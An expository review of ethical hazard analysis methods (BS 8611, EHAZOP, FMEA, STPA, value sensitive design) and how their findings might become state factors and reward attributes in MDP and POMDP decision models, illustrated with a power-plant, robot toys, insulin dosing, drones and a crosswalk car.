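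The 2016 edition describes 20 hazards in four categories: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal hazards include deception, addiction, and loss of privacy and employment. For each hazard, the standard lists the associated risk, ways to reduce it and ways to check that they work. The trade article *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017) reproduces one entry, in which a robot places inappropriate trust in a human. The risk is malign or inadequate human control, and the suggested remedy is a model of appropriate human control. This entry would cover the Waymo car in Austin that passed a school bus on a remote assistant's mistaken advice.

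BS 8611 also includes the benchmark that a robot's ethical risk should be no higher than that of a human operator performing the same action. Designers of the power plant could compare its policy with what a human dispatcher would do. This test is concrete, but it is weak if dispatchers have always cut off B first. BS 8611 is guidance, not a specification, so manufacturers cannot claim to comply with it.

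In March 2023, BSI replaced the first edition of *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices* to help users identify ethical risks better. The new edition changed the table of hazards and the clauses on ethical guidelines and verification. In its notice announcing the revision, BSI (2023) explained that new types of robots and new ethical hazards had appeared since 2016. It also warned that the mitigations it proposes may not be enough in every scenario.

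### Risk assessments of two robot toys

Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, tried out ethical risk assessment on an imaginary robot teddy bear. The assessor identifies hazards, judges how serious the risks are, and decides what to do about them. RoboTed recognises its owner's face, responds to hugs, tells stories and sings. It also has a child-minder mode in which parents can watch, listen and speak through the toy. Winfield and Winkle found 13 hazards, which they sorted into physical, psychological, privacy and security, and environmental risks. These are five of them:

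| Hazard | Risk | Level | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects the family | Medium | A function that makes RoboTed "need to sleep" |
| Deception | The child believes that RoboTed has feelings for her | Medium | A chatbot that avoids language suggesting feelings |
| Overtrust by parents | Parents rely on RoboTed to mind the child | High | Remove the child-minder function |
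| Lack of transparency | Nobody can investigate an accident because there are no logs | High | A secure data logger inside the toy |
| Unrecyclability | Old robots end up in landfill | Medium | Parts and materials that are easy to recycle |

Winfield and Winkle describe the levels as likelihoods, but they also justify removing the child-minder function by how serious the consequences would be. A designer who wanted to use these levels in an MDP would have to separate likelihood from severity.

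The 2016 edition of BS 8611 listed 20 hazards for robots in general but lacked at least five of the teddy bear's 13, including weak security, lack of transparency and unrecyclability. The revision may have added some of these, since *Stories and Computing*, a web page by a researcher who works on ethical hazard analysis, lists lack of transparency among the standard's hazards.

In *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with Purrble, a toy that is on sale. Purrble is a plush animal whose racing heartbeat slows when a child strokes it, which is meant to calm the child too. Its software is little more than a counter. For example, a stroke on the back adds 1 point, and turning the toy upside down subtracts 20. The assessors worried about outcomes that nothing in the counter represents. A child might come to depend on Purrble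 and become more anxious whenever it was unavailable, the toy might worsen tensions in a family, and other people might treat it as a sign of mental illness.

Several of these risks are indirect consequences of having such a toy in the house. Winfield and colleagues found them hard to identify from BS 8611 alone, and credit their discovery to the 11 assessors' mix of experience, which included psychology, ethics and social robotics. They acknowledge that the method is subjective and may miss some risks. Because there is no agreed way to measure hazards such as overtrust, they recommend that design teams consult users of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds, as well as psychologists or social scientists.

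### Guide words for ethical hazards

EHAZOP, short for ethical HAZOP, combines hazard lists with guide words. Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025) developed it for assistive robots. In *X-HAZOP*, they describe how a group applies guide words to a robot's functions, physical design and degree of autonomy, then discusses whether any ethical harm could follow. According to *Stories and Computing*, people can also use the method for an AI without a body, though it is recommended only for systems that deal with the public.

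Menon and colleagues use eight guide words: MORE, LESS, EARLY, LATE, OPPOSITE, DIFFERENT, IN ADDITION and NEVER. These describe deviations from what the user expects, whereas the guide words in an ordinary HAZOP describe deviations from what the designer intended. LATE, for example, means a function happens later than the user expects. A robot that works exactly as designed can therefore still deviate if its user expected something else.

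In the first workshop, the participants assessed three functions of ARI, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen:

- ARI reminds the user to take medication at a set time.
- ARI watches the user's activity and facial expressions, detects loneliness and offers to set up a video call with a relative.
- When the user hasn't moved for a while, ARI suggests stretching exercises, monitors them and gives feedback.

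The participants were five university researchers with backgrounds ranging from architecture to robotics. They had time for only some of the combinations of guide words and functions.

In the second workshop, thirteen students aged 13 to 17 at a school in Hatfield, England, spent half a day assessing the same three functions on Pepper, a smaller robot. Both groups noticed that the robot might not respect the user's culture, though the students noticed sooner than the researchers had. For example, some cultures value stillness and silence more than others.

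The two workshops produced three hazards that BS 8611 lacks. The first is "erosion of confidence", in which the robot's prompts lead users to doubt their own feelings. If a robot keeps suggesting that someone is lonely, that person may start to believe it. The second is "lack of associative control". A robot that always offers company as a remedy for something bad may change how the user thinks about company. The third is "cultural flattening". Users may see the robot's prompts as reflecting a culture they ought to join, and gradually lose touch with their own. The developers of EHAZOP had already mentioned this last concern when they introduced the method, so it is hard to tell how much the guide words contributed.

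Of the students who answered the question, 75% thought they would have missed at least one hazard without EHAZOP. This is encouraging, but it is their own impression after one workshop, and no comparison group discussed the robot for the same time without guide words. There was again too little time for the full analysis, and Menon and colleagues regard the results as a proof of concept. Older people who live alone are more obvious users of a robot that gives medication reminders and detects loneliness, and they might have raised different hazards than the students did.

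Menon and colleagues developed a companion procedure for improving plain-language descriptions of a robot, to make it easier for people without technical training to take part. So far they have tested it with writers revising their own fiction, so whether it improves descriptions of robots is still unknown.

### From a hazard to a factor and an attribute

None of these methods shows how to change the model once a hazard has been found. Someone still has to decide what the agent should observe, what it should be able to do, and which outcome to penalize. The changes needed for RoboTed's mitigations would vary widely. If RoboTed ran on an MDP, the sleep function would need a new action, a state factor for how long the child had played that day, and a reward attribute for excessive play. Removing the child-minder function would remove actions, while using recyclable materials would not change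 the model.

Two hazards from EHAZOP show how hazards could be translated into states and rewards. In the first, the exercise function interrupts users so often that they can no longer concentrate. The state would need one factor for whether the user is absorbed in something and another for the number of recent prompts. The reward attribute would be broken concentration.

Here is a single decision with invented numbers. Suppose a round of exercise is worth 3 to the user, an interruption costs 5 if the user is absorbed, and users who are sitting still are absorbed 30% of the time. Without the factor, a prompt is worth $3 - 0.3 \times 5 = 1.5$ on average, so the robot always interrupts. With the factor, it prompts only users who aren't absorbed, and the average rises to $0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$. In practice, the robot can't see whether someone is meditating or merely bored, so the designer would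 need a POMDP. If $p$ is the probability that the user is absorbed, the robot should prompt only if

$$3 - 5p > 0$$

that is, if $p$ is below 0.6. But to estimate $p$ well, the robot may have to watch the user more closely, which makes the loss of privacy worse.

The second hazard is that the robot monitors people who never consented or have forgotten that they did. The designer could add consent as a state factor, with the values CURRENT, LAPSED and REFUSED. The robot cannot observe what the user remembers, so the designer might treat consent as lapsed after a certain time without a reminder. The reward attribute would be minutes of monitoring without current consent. The model also needs actions for asking again and for switching the monitoring off, because otherwise the robot could not stop incurring the penalty. A designer who considers consent a right would forbid monitoring when consent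 is REFUSED, instead of only penalizing it.

Erosion of confidence is much harder to translate into states and rewards. The natural state factor would be whether users want company, judged independently of what the robot has told them. But the robot can learn this only from their behaviour, which its prompts influence. If users accept more calls, the robot may have detected their loneliness correctly, or it may have talked them into feeling lonely. The obvious reward attribute, the number of calls accepted, would encourage the robot to do more of whatever causes the harm.

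Periodic interviews by a person might help distinguish the two explanations, but they would be too infrequent to guide each prompt. The designer could instead limit the number of prompts per week, or let users request calls but never have the robot suggest them. Both options restrict the robot's actions without requiring the designer to measure the harm.

### Applying guide words to a power cut

A designer can try the same approach on the power plant, again by analogy. The action is cutting supply to a neighbourhood. This table applies three of EHAZOP's guide words to it from the residents' point of view:

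| Guide word | What if... | State factor | Reward attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORE | the cut lasts longer than residents expect? | Hours each neighbourhood has been without power | Spoiled food and medicines |
| EARLY | the cut comes before the announced time? | The time announced for the next cut, if any | People cut off without notice |
| IN ADDITION | the cut also stops the pumps that supply water to another neighbourhood? | Water left in that neighbourhood's tank | Hours without water |

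MORE exposes a weakness in the original states, which record only whether a neighbourhood's demand is FULFILLED or UNFULFILLED and so don't distinguish the eighth hour of an outage from the first. Suppose each of the first four consecutive hours of an outage does 1 unit of harm, because refrigerators stay cold, and each later hour does 10. In an eight-hour shortage, cutting off B throughout does $4 \times 1 + 4 \times 10 = 44$ units of harm, while cutting off B for four hours and then A for four does 8. The plant can find the second policy only if the states record how long each outage has lasted and the rewards depend on that duration.

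The guide word EARLY leads to the same distinction as the earlier noon warning example. IN ADDITION brings in people the model counted as unaffected. Their neighbourhood has power, so its demand is FULFILLED, but they have no running water.

The full exercise would not take long. The plant has three kinds of action (raising the price, lowering it and cutting supply) and four kinds of state factor (price, demand, fulfilment and excess power). Applying eight guide words to each of these seven items produces 56 questions, about as many as Guiochet's method generates for the task of helping a patient stand up.

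But the team still has to answer the question that a guide word raises. MORE could lead them to the homes with ventilators if someone in the room works for the local hospital or has a relative who uses a ventilator. A team of power engineers might think of spoiled food and stop there. So the choice of participants probably matters at least as much as the choice of guide words.

Because EHAZOP relies on expectations, it can also miss unfair treatment that people have come to expect. If the plant has cut off B in each of the last ten shortages, the residents expect to lose power in the eleventh. That cut is no earlier, longer or different than they expected, so none of the guide words draws attention to it. A hazard list with an entry for unfair treatment could prompt the team to consider it. The team could also ask how the cut differs from what the residents are entitled to expect.

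## How can failure and control analysis be applied?

A designer can also start from what the system does, using two standard methods from safety engineering. They can use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to identify how each function could fail, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to identify when each action would cause harm. Engineers developed both methods for physical systems such as aircraft and power stations, and researchers have since applied them to machine learning products. Researchers have also applied STPA to reinforcement learning, so it comes closest to a method for MDPs.

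### Scoring failures with FMEA

Engineers have used FMEA since the 1940s, including for the space shuttle and American nuclear plants. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied it to the development of text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. An FMEA team works through these steps:

1. List the functions of the system, or the steps of a process.
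2. For each one, identify failure modes, which are the ways it could go wrong.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Find the cause and score how likely it is to occur, again from 1 to 10.
5. Find the controls that could detect the failure and score detection from 1 to 10, where 10 means that detection is least likely.
6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number.
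7. Recommend remedies, starting with the failures that have the highest numbers.

It is easy to score detection backwards. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) prints a scale on which 10 means easiest to detect. A team using this scale would rank failures lower for being hard to detect, when it should rank them higher.

One step in preparing training data for a text-to-image model is to remove records that contain sensitive information. Suppose nobody told the team to do this. The finished model might then reproduce private data, which Rismani and colleagues gave a severity of 10. They scored its occurrence at 4. They scored detection at 2, because the developers check the data before training starts. The risk priority number is $10 \times 4 \times 2 = 80$. Here it is beside two other failures of the same step:

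| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sensitive data is removed | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| Only some sensitive data is removed | 9 | 7 | 5 | 315 |
| Harmless data is removed too, so the training set is too small | 8 | 7 | 2 | 112 |

A team that followed these numbers would deal with the small training set before the complete loss of privacy protection. That order may be wrong, because the scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank failures without measuring how far apart they are. From severities of 10 and 8, the team can tell only that the privacy failure is worse. If it is ten times as harmful as the small training set, severities of 100 and 10 would be closer to the truth. The products would then be 800 and 140, and the team would deal with the privacy failure first.

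An MDP also multiplies harm by probability, but the multiplication is valid there because probabilities are real quantities and the designer sets rewards by deciding how much worse one outcome is than another. So a designer can use the FMEA columns and ignore the final number. The effect suggests a reward attribute, and the occurrence score is a prompt to estimate a transition probability. A high detection score may mean the agent lacks an observation or a state factor.

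FMEA is weakest where nothing fails, such as when the plant cuts off neighbourhood B in every shortage. It works better for functions that serve some people worse than others. Of the 22 failure modes that Rismani and colleagues found in data preparation, 12 had clear social or ethical implications. In one, a filter for non-English text also removes new English words used by particular social groups, so artists from those groups get a worse tool. Similarly, warnings that the power plant sends by text message don't reach residents without a mobile phone, so the designer might add a state factor for the share of each neighbourhood's residents that a warning has reached.

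### Finding unsafe actions with STPA

STPA rests on the idea that accidents can happen even when every component works, because something in the system was not under adequate control. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, provide the standard guide. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, includes flawed assumptions and missing design requirements among the causes that the method can help anticipate. It has four steps:

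1. **Losses and hazards.** The analyst lists the losses to prevent, where a loss is damage to anything that stakeholders value. A hazard in STPA is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions outside it.
2. **Control structure.** The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls what. Control actions run downwards and feedback runs upwards. Each controller also has a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls.
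3. **Unsafe control actions.** For every control action, the analyst looks for situations in which it would be hazardous not to take it, to take it, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst works out why a controller might act in this way, for example because feedback is missing or its process model is wrong.

The results become safety requirements. A full description of an unsafe control action names the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the hazard. The context is the most useful part for an MDP designer. The slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* give the example of a chemical reactor in which catalyst is dangerous unless water is flowing through a condenser. Leaving the water off is therefore unsafe only when there is catalyst in the reactor, and a controller without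 information about the catalyst cannot determine whether it is safe to do so.

In an MDP, that information has to be in the state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems (2021)* points out that control theory and reinforcement learning share the concept of a state, and that a control input corresponds to an action and a controller to a policy. The rest of STPA translates almost as easily:

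| STPA | Decision model |
|---|---|
| Control action | Action |
| Process model | State, or the probabilities over states in a POMDP |
| Feedback | Observations |
| Hazard | A set of states to avoid |
| Loss | Reward attribute |
| Context that makes an action unsafe | Candidate state factor |

The last row is an analogy, since safety engineers use these contexts to write requirements rather than to choose state spaces. But a designer can apply it by finding the contexts in which each action in the model would be unsafe, then checking whether the model's states can represent those contexts.

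### When is it unsafe to cut the power?

For the power plant, the losses might be death or injury, suffering from cold, money, and a fair distribution of outages. This table applies the third step to one action, cutting supply to neighbourhood B:

| Type | Unsafe when... | Candidate state factor |
|---|---|---|
| Not cutting | a storm has brought a live line down in the street | Fallen line reported: YES or NO |
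| Cutting | homes there depend on medical equipment, or B also lost power last time | Medical equipment; neighbourhood cut last |
| Cutting too late | the heated public shelter has closed for the night | Hours until the shelter closes |
| Keeping the cut too long | the batteries of ventilators are running out | Battery hours left |
| Ending the cut too soon | a repair crew is still working on the line | Crew at work: YES or NO |

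The first row is easy to miss because the task includes only one reason for the plant to cut supply, a shortage. A fallen line can be another reason, even on an evening with plenty of power. Without a factor for fallen lines, the reward function penalizes a cut that could save somebody's life.

The third row shows that a missing factor can also distort the timing of an action. Suppose that at seven on a winter evening, the plant can cut off B at a harm of 9 or wait an hour. There is a 60% chance that demand falls in the meantime and no cut is necessary. If a cut at eight also does a harm of 9, waiting costs $0.4 \times 9 = 3.6$ on average, so the plant should wait. But if the shelter closes at eight, residents can no longer get to it, and a later cut does a harm of, say, 40. Waiting then costs $0.4 \times 40 = 16$, and the plant should cut at seven while people can still leave. A model without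 the shelter always waits. (The numbers are invented and ignore discounting.)

The control structure can reveal more. In the original model, the only feedback from residents to the plant is their demand for power. If the plant raises the price and a pensioner turns off the heating because it is too expensive, the plant registers only a fall in demand, which makes its task easier. Raising the price is therefore unsafe when it is cold and residents are poor, and the model has no factor for either. Three kinds of action and four types of error give the designer only 12 questions, compared with 56 for the guide words, though each question can have many answers.

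The fourth step helps the designer choose a remedy. Suppose the plant cuts off a street where somebody uses a ventilator. There are several possible explanations:

- The states have no factor for medical equipment, so the designer should add one.
- The factor exists but the register is out of date, so the plant needs better observations, or a POMDP that allows for errors in the register.
- The factor is correct but the penalty is too small, so the rewards need to change.
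- The plant chose the right street and a faulty switch disconnected the wrong one, so the engineers should fix the switch.

Adding state factors after an accident helps only in the first case. The Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin is an example of the second case.

### What practitioners valued and doubted

Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies whose work involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. In the second half of the interview, the interviewer explained FMEA using the example of a car tyre and STPA using the example of a new surgical technique. Participants then described how they might apply each method to a system they had assessed before.

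They liked the structure that both methods would bring to their often improvised work. Several valued the orderly sequence of an FMEA. They appreciated that STPA starts from stakeholders and losses and shows how a system fits into a larger decision process. One praised the "quadrant logic" of the four types of unsafe control action. Some suggested treating unsafe control actions as design choices, which would make the analysis most useful early in development.

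Participants' main doubts about FMEA concerned context. It provides no systematic way to think about how people interact with a system, and participants wanted it to specify who suffers each effect. They also doubted that they could list every failure mode of a new technology. They worried that STPA's arrows for control and feedback would misrepresent social relationships, and they found it hard to decide where to draw the system's boundary, especially for harms to the environment. Both methods seemed difficult to apply to a general-purpose model with no defined use. This last doubt matters less for most MDPs because they are designed for a known purpose, such as controlling a power plant.

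The obstacles participants named were mostly organisational. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and a risk assessment can delay a launch. Ethical reviews are sometimes optional, it is often unclear who is responsible for a component, and the reviewers may have no power to act on what they find. Participants also lacked time, data and colleagues with different backgrounds. One product manager felt that the two methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new kind of person. STPA seemed harder to introduce than FMEA, because many participants already knew something like FMEA, and they wanted evidence that STPA worked before investing in it.

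These were first impressions from participants who were not safety engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method and ten discussing it. Most participants worked in North America, and four of the six companies were large multinationals. The interviews are therefore better evidence about obstacles, which the participants dealt with every day, than about how well either method works. Rismani and colleagues add that a team, however well trained, can use these methods to make a gender classification system slightly safer, but not to decide whether anyone should build it.

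Time may be less of an obstacle than participants feared, at least for a first attempt. In the later text-to-image study, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours applying either method to one stage of development, not counting the workshops and interviews that supplied the information. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA (2025)* recommends that AI companies try STPA on one narrow problem with one or two people, and estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. The designer of a decision model could start even smaller, by analyzing only the action that seems most likely to hurt someone.

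### Insulin doses and the right losses

The text-to-image study also showed how STPA can be applied to the people who build a system. Rismani and colleagues drew a control structure in which a responsible AI team sets requirements for a product team. One unsafe control action was setting the requirements too late for the product team to build the filters. Examining the finished model would not reveal that cause. Rismani and colleagues cautiously call their results a proof of concept, and none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

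In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) developed this work into PHASE, a guideline for applying STPA to AI systems. They broadened the first step to include three kinds of loss: threats to safety, poor performance, and "sociotechnical" losses, such as the loss of privacy, justice or a sense of identity. To find sociotechnical losses, analysts study stakeholders' values, regulations and published lists of harms. The guideline recommends listing four to six losses, and no more than ten. Rismani and colleagues concede that this cannot make an analyst's list complete, but when the list is written down, other people can see what is missing and challenge it.

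They tried PHASE on three systems, including one at the research stage that uses reinforcement learning to choose insulin doses for people with diabetes. The analysts, including a researcher who develops such algorithms, listed four losses: life or injury, quality of life (including comfort and autonomy), efficiency, and money. For the system in operation, they identified two hazards, a dose that is too large and a dose that is too small. They then found 17 unsafe control actions, such as the agent ordering too much insulin or the pump delivering it late. None of the 17 was directly about a social or ethical risk.

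The list of losses included autonomy, but the ethical concern seems to have disappeared in the next step, when both hazards were about doses. Rismani and colleagues linked each hazard to all four losses, so a reviewer who checked only that every loss had a hazard would have found nothing wrong. A better test is to ask whether a loss could still occur if none of the hazards did. A patient can receive the right dose and still lose autonomy, for example if the pump never lets her postpone one. The analyst could add the hazard that the pump acts against the patient's wishes. Giving a dose would then be unsafe when she has asked the pump to wait, and the model would need a state factor for that request.

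When they analysed the system's design, Rismani and colleagues treated the developer as the controller. The developer's control actions included specifying the reward function, choosing the state features and building the training environment. This is the most direct application of STPA to the choices an MDP designer makes. The loss scenarios included a reward that favours a quick drop in blood sugar over long-term health, a state that leaves out important physiological signs, and training data that excludes under-represented patients. Several of these scenarios arose because clinicians' feedback was lacking. But the hazards were again doses that are too large or too small, so the analysis focused on mistakes that would lead to a wrong dose.

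### Tracing an accident back to the reward function

Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, had already argued that an analysis should cover a system's development as well as its operation. They surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, most of them vehicles, ships and robots. Only two of the papers modelled both development and operation. All 31 considered safety, five also considered security, two privacy and one reliability, but none considered fairness. Engineers can use STPA to analyse other values, but they have rarely done so.

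DeepSTPA extends STPA's control structure to include the stages of development, from preparing the data or simulation to evaluating the trained model. It also treats the layers of the neural network as parts of the control structure. The method was demonstrated on an automatic braking system trained by reinforcement learning. One of the unsafe control actions identified was "Incomplete reward function design", in which a developer forgets a secondary goal. With the extended diagram, an analyst can trace a braking error back to this omission, whereas an analyst who models only the car on the road may trace it no further than the wrong braking signal.

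However, the label "incomplete" does not identify the missing goal. Qi and colleagues listed only damage to the car, damage to its surroundings and human injury as outcomes to prevent, so even a careful developer might never consider the passenger's fear or the cyclist's discomfort. The paper's detailed remedies address a different problem, a gap between estimated and actual action values inside the network. They include more varied training data and reward shaping, which can itself reward the wrong behaviour.

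Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive in identifying hazards and causes, and ordinary STPA as partial. These are their own ratings, and a larger diagram will contain more places where something can go wrong. They also rate DeepSTPA as slower, costlier and more difficult. For the designer of a small MDP, the part of DeepSTPA that covers development is probably worth the effort. The part that covers layers applies only if the policy is a neural network, and has little to do with which situations the states should distinguish.

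### Starting from a trained agent

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens et al., 2026) adapts the method to agents whose policy is a neural network. Nobody can read such a policy like a control diagram, so the analyst divides the agent's mission into phases and tests each one separately. The analyst lists losses and hazards as usual, then works out how the trained agent's actions could be unsafe in each phase. The analyst then adds wind, faulty sensors or slow motors to the simulation and studies the failures. The findings lead to limits on where the agent may operate, or to changes in its rewards and training.

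They tried this on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The listed losses were death or injury, property damage, damage to the drone and failure of the mission. The agent trained for 20 million time steps, after which they tested how well it flew around a tree:

| Wind speed (m/s) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

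With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength. They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles resemble those in training.

That conclusion seems too generous. The baseline test had 20 flights, and a drone that fails one flight in ten still has a 12% chance of completing 20 in a row. Even without wind, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres. The paper proposes extra training at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but leaves the results of retraining for future work. The study therefore shows how an analyst can find a weakness in a trained agent, but it does not yet show that the full cycle produces a safer agent.

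An analyst can use RL-STPA only after somebody has chosen the states and rewards. If the analysis reveals that a state factor is missing, the team has to change the model and train the agent again. PHASE can begin while the model is still being designed, when adding a factor takes much less work. However, tests of a trained agent can expose behaviour that nobody would have predicted from a diagram.

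The list of losses matters even more here, because it also determines what the analyst puts into the simulation. None of the four losses would lead anyone to ask whether the drone wakes people at night. To cover this, a designer would add loss of sleep in the first step, and then a hazard, such as the drone flying low past occupied homes after dark. The agent would need state factors for the time and the distance to the nearest home, and a reward attribute for noise. The simulation would also need to include homes, because varying only the wind and the trees would not show whether the drone wakes anyone.

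## How do stakeholders' values become states and rewards?

An STPA analyst starts from losses of things that stakeholders value, but someone first has to find out what those things are. One way to do this is value sensitive design, which researchers have developed since the mid-1990s for technologies ranging from web browsers to medical implants. A Stanford University team has also applied it to a decision model, a POMDP for a self-driving car.

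### Finding out who is affected

*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) defines a value as something important to people in their lives, especially if it is morally important. Designers look for values in three kinds of investigation, which they repeat as the design develops. In a conceptual investigation, they work out whom the system affects, which values are at stake, and what a word like "privacy" means for this system. In an empirical investigation, they study these people, for example by interviewing them. In a technical investigation, they examine how features of the design support or hinder each value.

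For the power plant, a conceptual investigation might suggest that residents care about their health. Interviews might then reveal that one family fears outages because one of them relies on a ventilator. A technical investigation would show that the plant's original states cannot represent that family's situation.

Direct stakeholders interact with the system, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it but rarely or never interact with it. The plant's dispatcher is a direct stakeholder, and a patient who travels from another town to a clinic in neighbourhood B is an indirect one. A designer who works from the plant's demand data will never come across this patient, because the patient uses no power at home in either neighbourhood.

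Supporting one value can also damage another. Friedman and colleagues call this a value tension, and it can arise within one person. For example, someone on a ventilator may want the plant to spare her street but not want the utility to know that she is ill.

The method's website, *About VSD*, distinguishes stakeholders' values from the designers' values and from those the technology explicitly supports. This distinction is useful when writing a reward function, because a penalty of 9 looks the same whether it came from interviews, company policy or the designer's guess.

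Some techniques in value sensitive design come from participatory design, in which the people affected by a system help design it rather than only answer questions. Even residents who don't know what an MDP is could work with the plant's designers to compare two evenings that the model scores equally and decide whether the scores should differ.

### A car approaching a crosswalk it can't see

Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, started from three values that human drivers balance: safety, legality and mobility. They used a modified form of value sensitive design to develop a speed controller for a car approaching a crosswalk when something blocks its view. They chose a POMDP because the car has to act on the probability that somebody is crossing. They tested the controller in real time on an experimental car on a closed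 course.

*Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018), a preprint from four months earlier, describes a model of this kind in detail. In its scenario, a large parked vehicle hides part of a crosswalk on a two-lane road. The POMDP sets only the autonomous vehicle's speed, and a separate controller steers.

| Part of the model | Contents |
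|---|---|
| States | Speed, from 0 to 10 m/s in steps of 1; distance along a 60-metre path, in steps of half a metre; pedestrian crossing, YES or NO |
| Actions | Drive at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the desired speed |
| Observations | How much of the area ahead the sensors can't see, in ten levels; whether a detector reports a pedestrian |
| Rewards | +100 for reaching the end of the path; −50 for not yielding to a pedestrian; −5 for driving faster than 6 m/s when the car sees no pedestrian |

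This gives about 2,600 states. The preprint does not connect its rewards to values, but the links are easy to see. The reward for finishing the path represents mobility. The penalty for not yielding represents both safety and legality, since the law requires the car to yield. The small penalty for speed represents safety when the car doesn't know whether anyone is there.

The speed penalty shows how a reward can fail to capture the value behind it. Thornton wanted to discourage the car from speeding past something that blocks its view of a crosswalk. But in this model the blocked view is an observation, not a state factor, and the penalty as implemented applies whenever the car is fast and sees nobody. A designer could tie the penalty to the car's position on this one road, but the same rule would slow the car needlessly on a road with a clear view.

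The weight of the penalty for not yielding is also hard to judge without knowing the length of a time step. The penalty applies at each step in which the car keeps moving while somebody is crossing, so the total depends on how many steps the car takes to get past. If it takes one step, a car that ignores the pedestrian and finishes the path scores $100 - 50 = 50$ before discounting, which is more than the 0 for a car that never moves. If it takes three, the car scores $100 - 150 = -50$.

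In simulation, Thornton compared the POMDP with two other controllers. One had perfect information about the pedestrian, and the other simply drove more slowly when visibility was lower.

| Controller | Pedestrian hidden behind the parked vehicle | Pedestrian in view |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | Yields | Yields |
| Slower when it sees less | Slows, then speeds up and narrowly misses the pedestrian | Stops |
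| POMDP | Creeps up behind the parked vehicle and gets stuck | Barely gets around the parked vehicle, then stops |

The POMDP protected the hidden pedestrian but failed on mobility, partly for a reason outside the decision model. The steering controller plans less far ahead at low speeds, so at about 2 m/s it could no longer find a way around the parked vehicle. Thornton also concluded that the model of what the sensors would detect needed improvement. A designer who saw only that the car was too cautious might have reduced the penalties, making the car more dangerous without fixing either problem.

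A result like this is a reason to repeat the investigations. Thornton's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, presents two such iterations for a pedestrian crosswalk. Both use a POMDP, and Thornton tested both on an experimental car on a closed course. Elsewhere in the thesis, Thornton uses moral theories to motivate the form of the controller, with duties as rules and consequences as costs.

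Drivers already balance safety, legality and mobility, so a designer could probably have named these values without any special method. The less obvious distinctions concern particular people. For example, a blind pedestrian may not notice that a quiet car has stopped, so both may wait. The preprint's model includes only one fact about pedestrians, which is whether one is crossing. If the designers had talked to blind people, they might have added a factor for a white cane and an action for signalling by sound.

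### A workshop for engineers

In 2016 the US road safety regulator asked companies to explain how they had handled ethical considerations, meaning conflicts among values, when designing automated vehicles. Some manufacturers and engineering bodies objected that it was unclear how to do this, and the regulator dropped the requirement a year later. Millar, Paz and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles*, tried to fill the gap. They considered value sensitive design too open-ended for engineers, who like efficient and consistent procedures, so they built a series of short exercises around it:

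1. List everyone the design affects, directly or indirectly, with a target of at least 20 stakeholders in five minutes.
2. Choose three to five of them and write down their goals, such as getting home, and their values, such as mobility.
3. Describe up to four tensions by completing a sentence that begins with one value, names another that conflicts with it, and explains why.
4. Try to resolve one of the tensions.
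5. Sketch some solutions and present one to the other groups.

Millar and colleagues suggest three ways to resolve a tension between two values. Their framework was not written for MDPs, but each way would affect a different part of one. Dissolving the tension means satisfying both values fully, for example with a footbridge over the road, and usually requires a new action or a change to the world outside the model. A compromise partly satisfies each value and requires an action between the extremes, such as slowing down without stopping. In a tradeoff, one value gives way to the other, and the designer has to decide how large one penalty should be relative to another.

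After seven trial workshops, Millar and colleagues ran a four-hour workshop with 16 people from the automated vehicle industry, most of them engineers. Groups of three or four first spent 15 minutes working out what a car should do when it is 100 feet from a crosswalk on a road with a 25 mph speed limit, and a pedestrian at the edge has a 20% chance of stepping out. They then heard about the framework and went through the exercises.

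In the first 15 minutes, some groups wrote down values, and some mentioned the pedestrian and the people in the car. Their lists of stakeholders became much longer once they used the framework. Participants called this part "eye opening" and thought they could use pieces of the method at work. However, longer lists were to be expected, because the groups were first asked to propose solutions and later asked to list at least 20 stakeholders. Millar and colleagues did not measure whether the final designs were better.

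Participants found it hard to name values and complained that there was "no logical process to narrow down the stakeholders". Millar and colleagues had deliberately not prescribed one, so that groups wouldn't just pick the obvious stakeholders. They argue that engineers benefit from practice at making uncomfortable decisions and justifying them, though they also planned to add more guidance. The complaint matters because a group that lists 20 stakeholders and continues with three may drop the one who would have revealed a distinction missing from the model. The designer of an MDP could instead keep all 20 and briefly ask what each would notice that the model doesn't represent.

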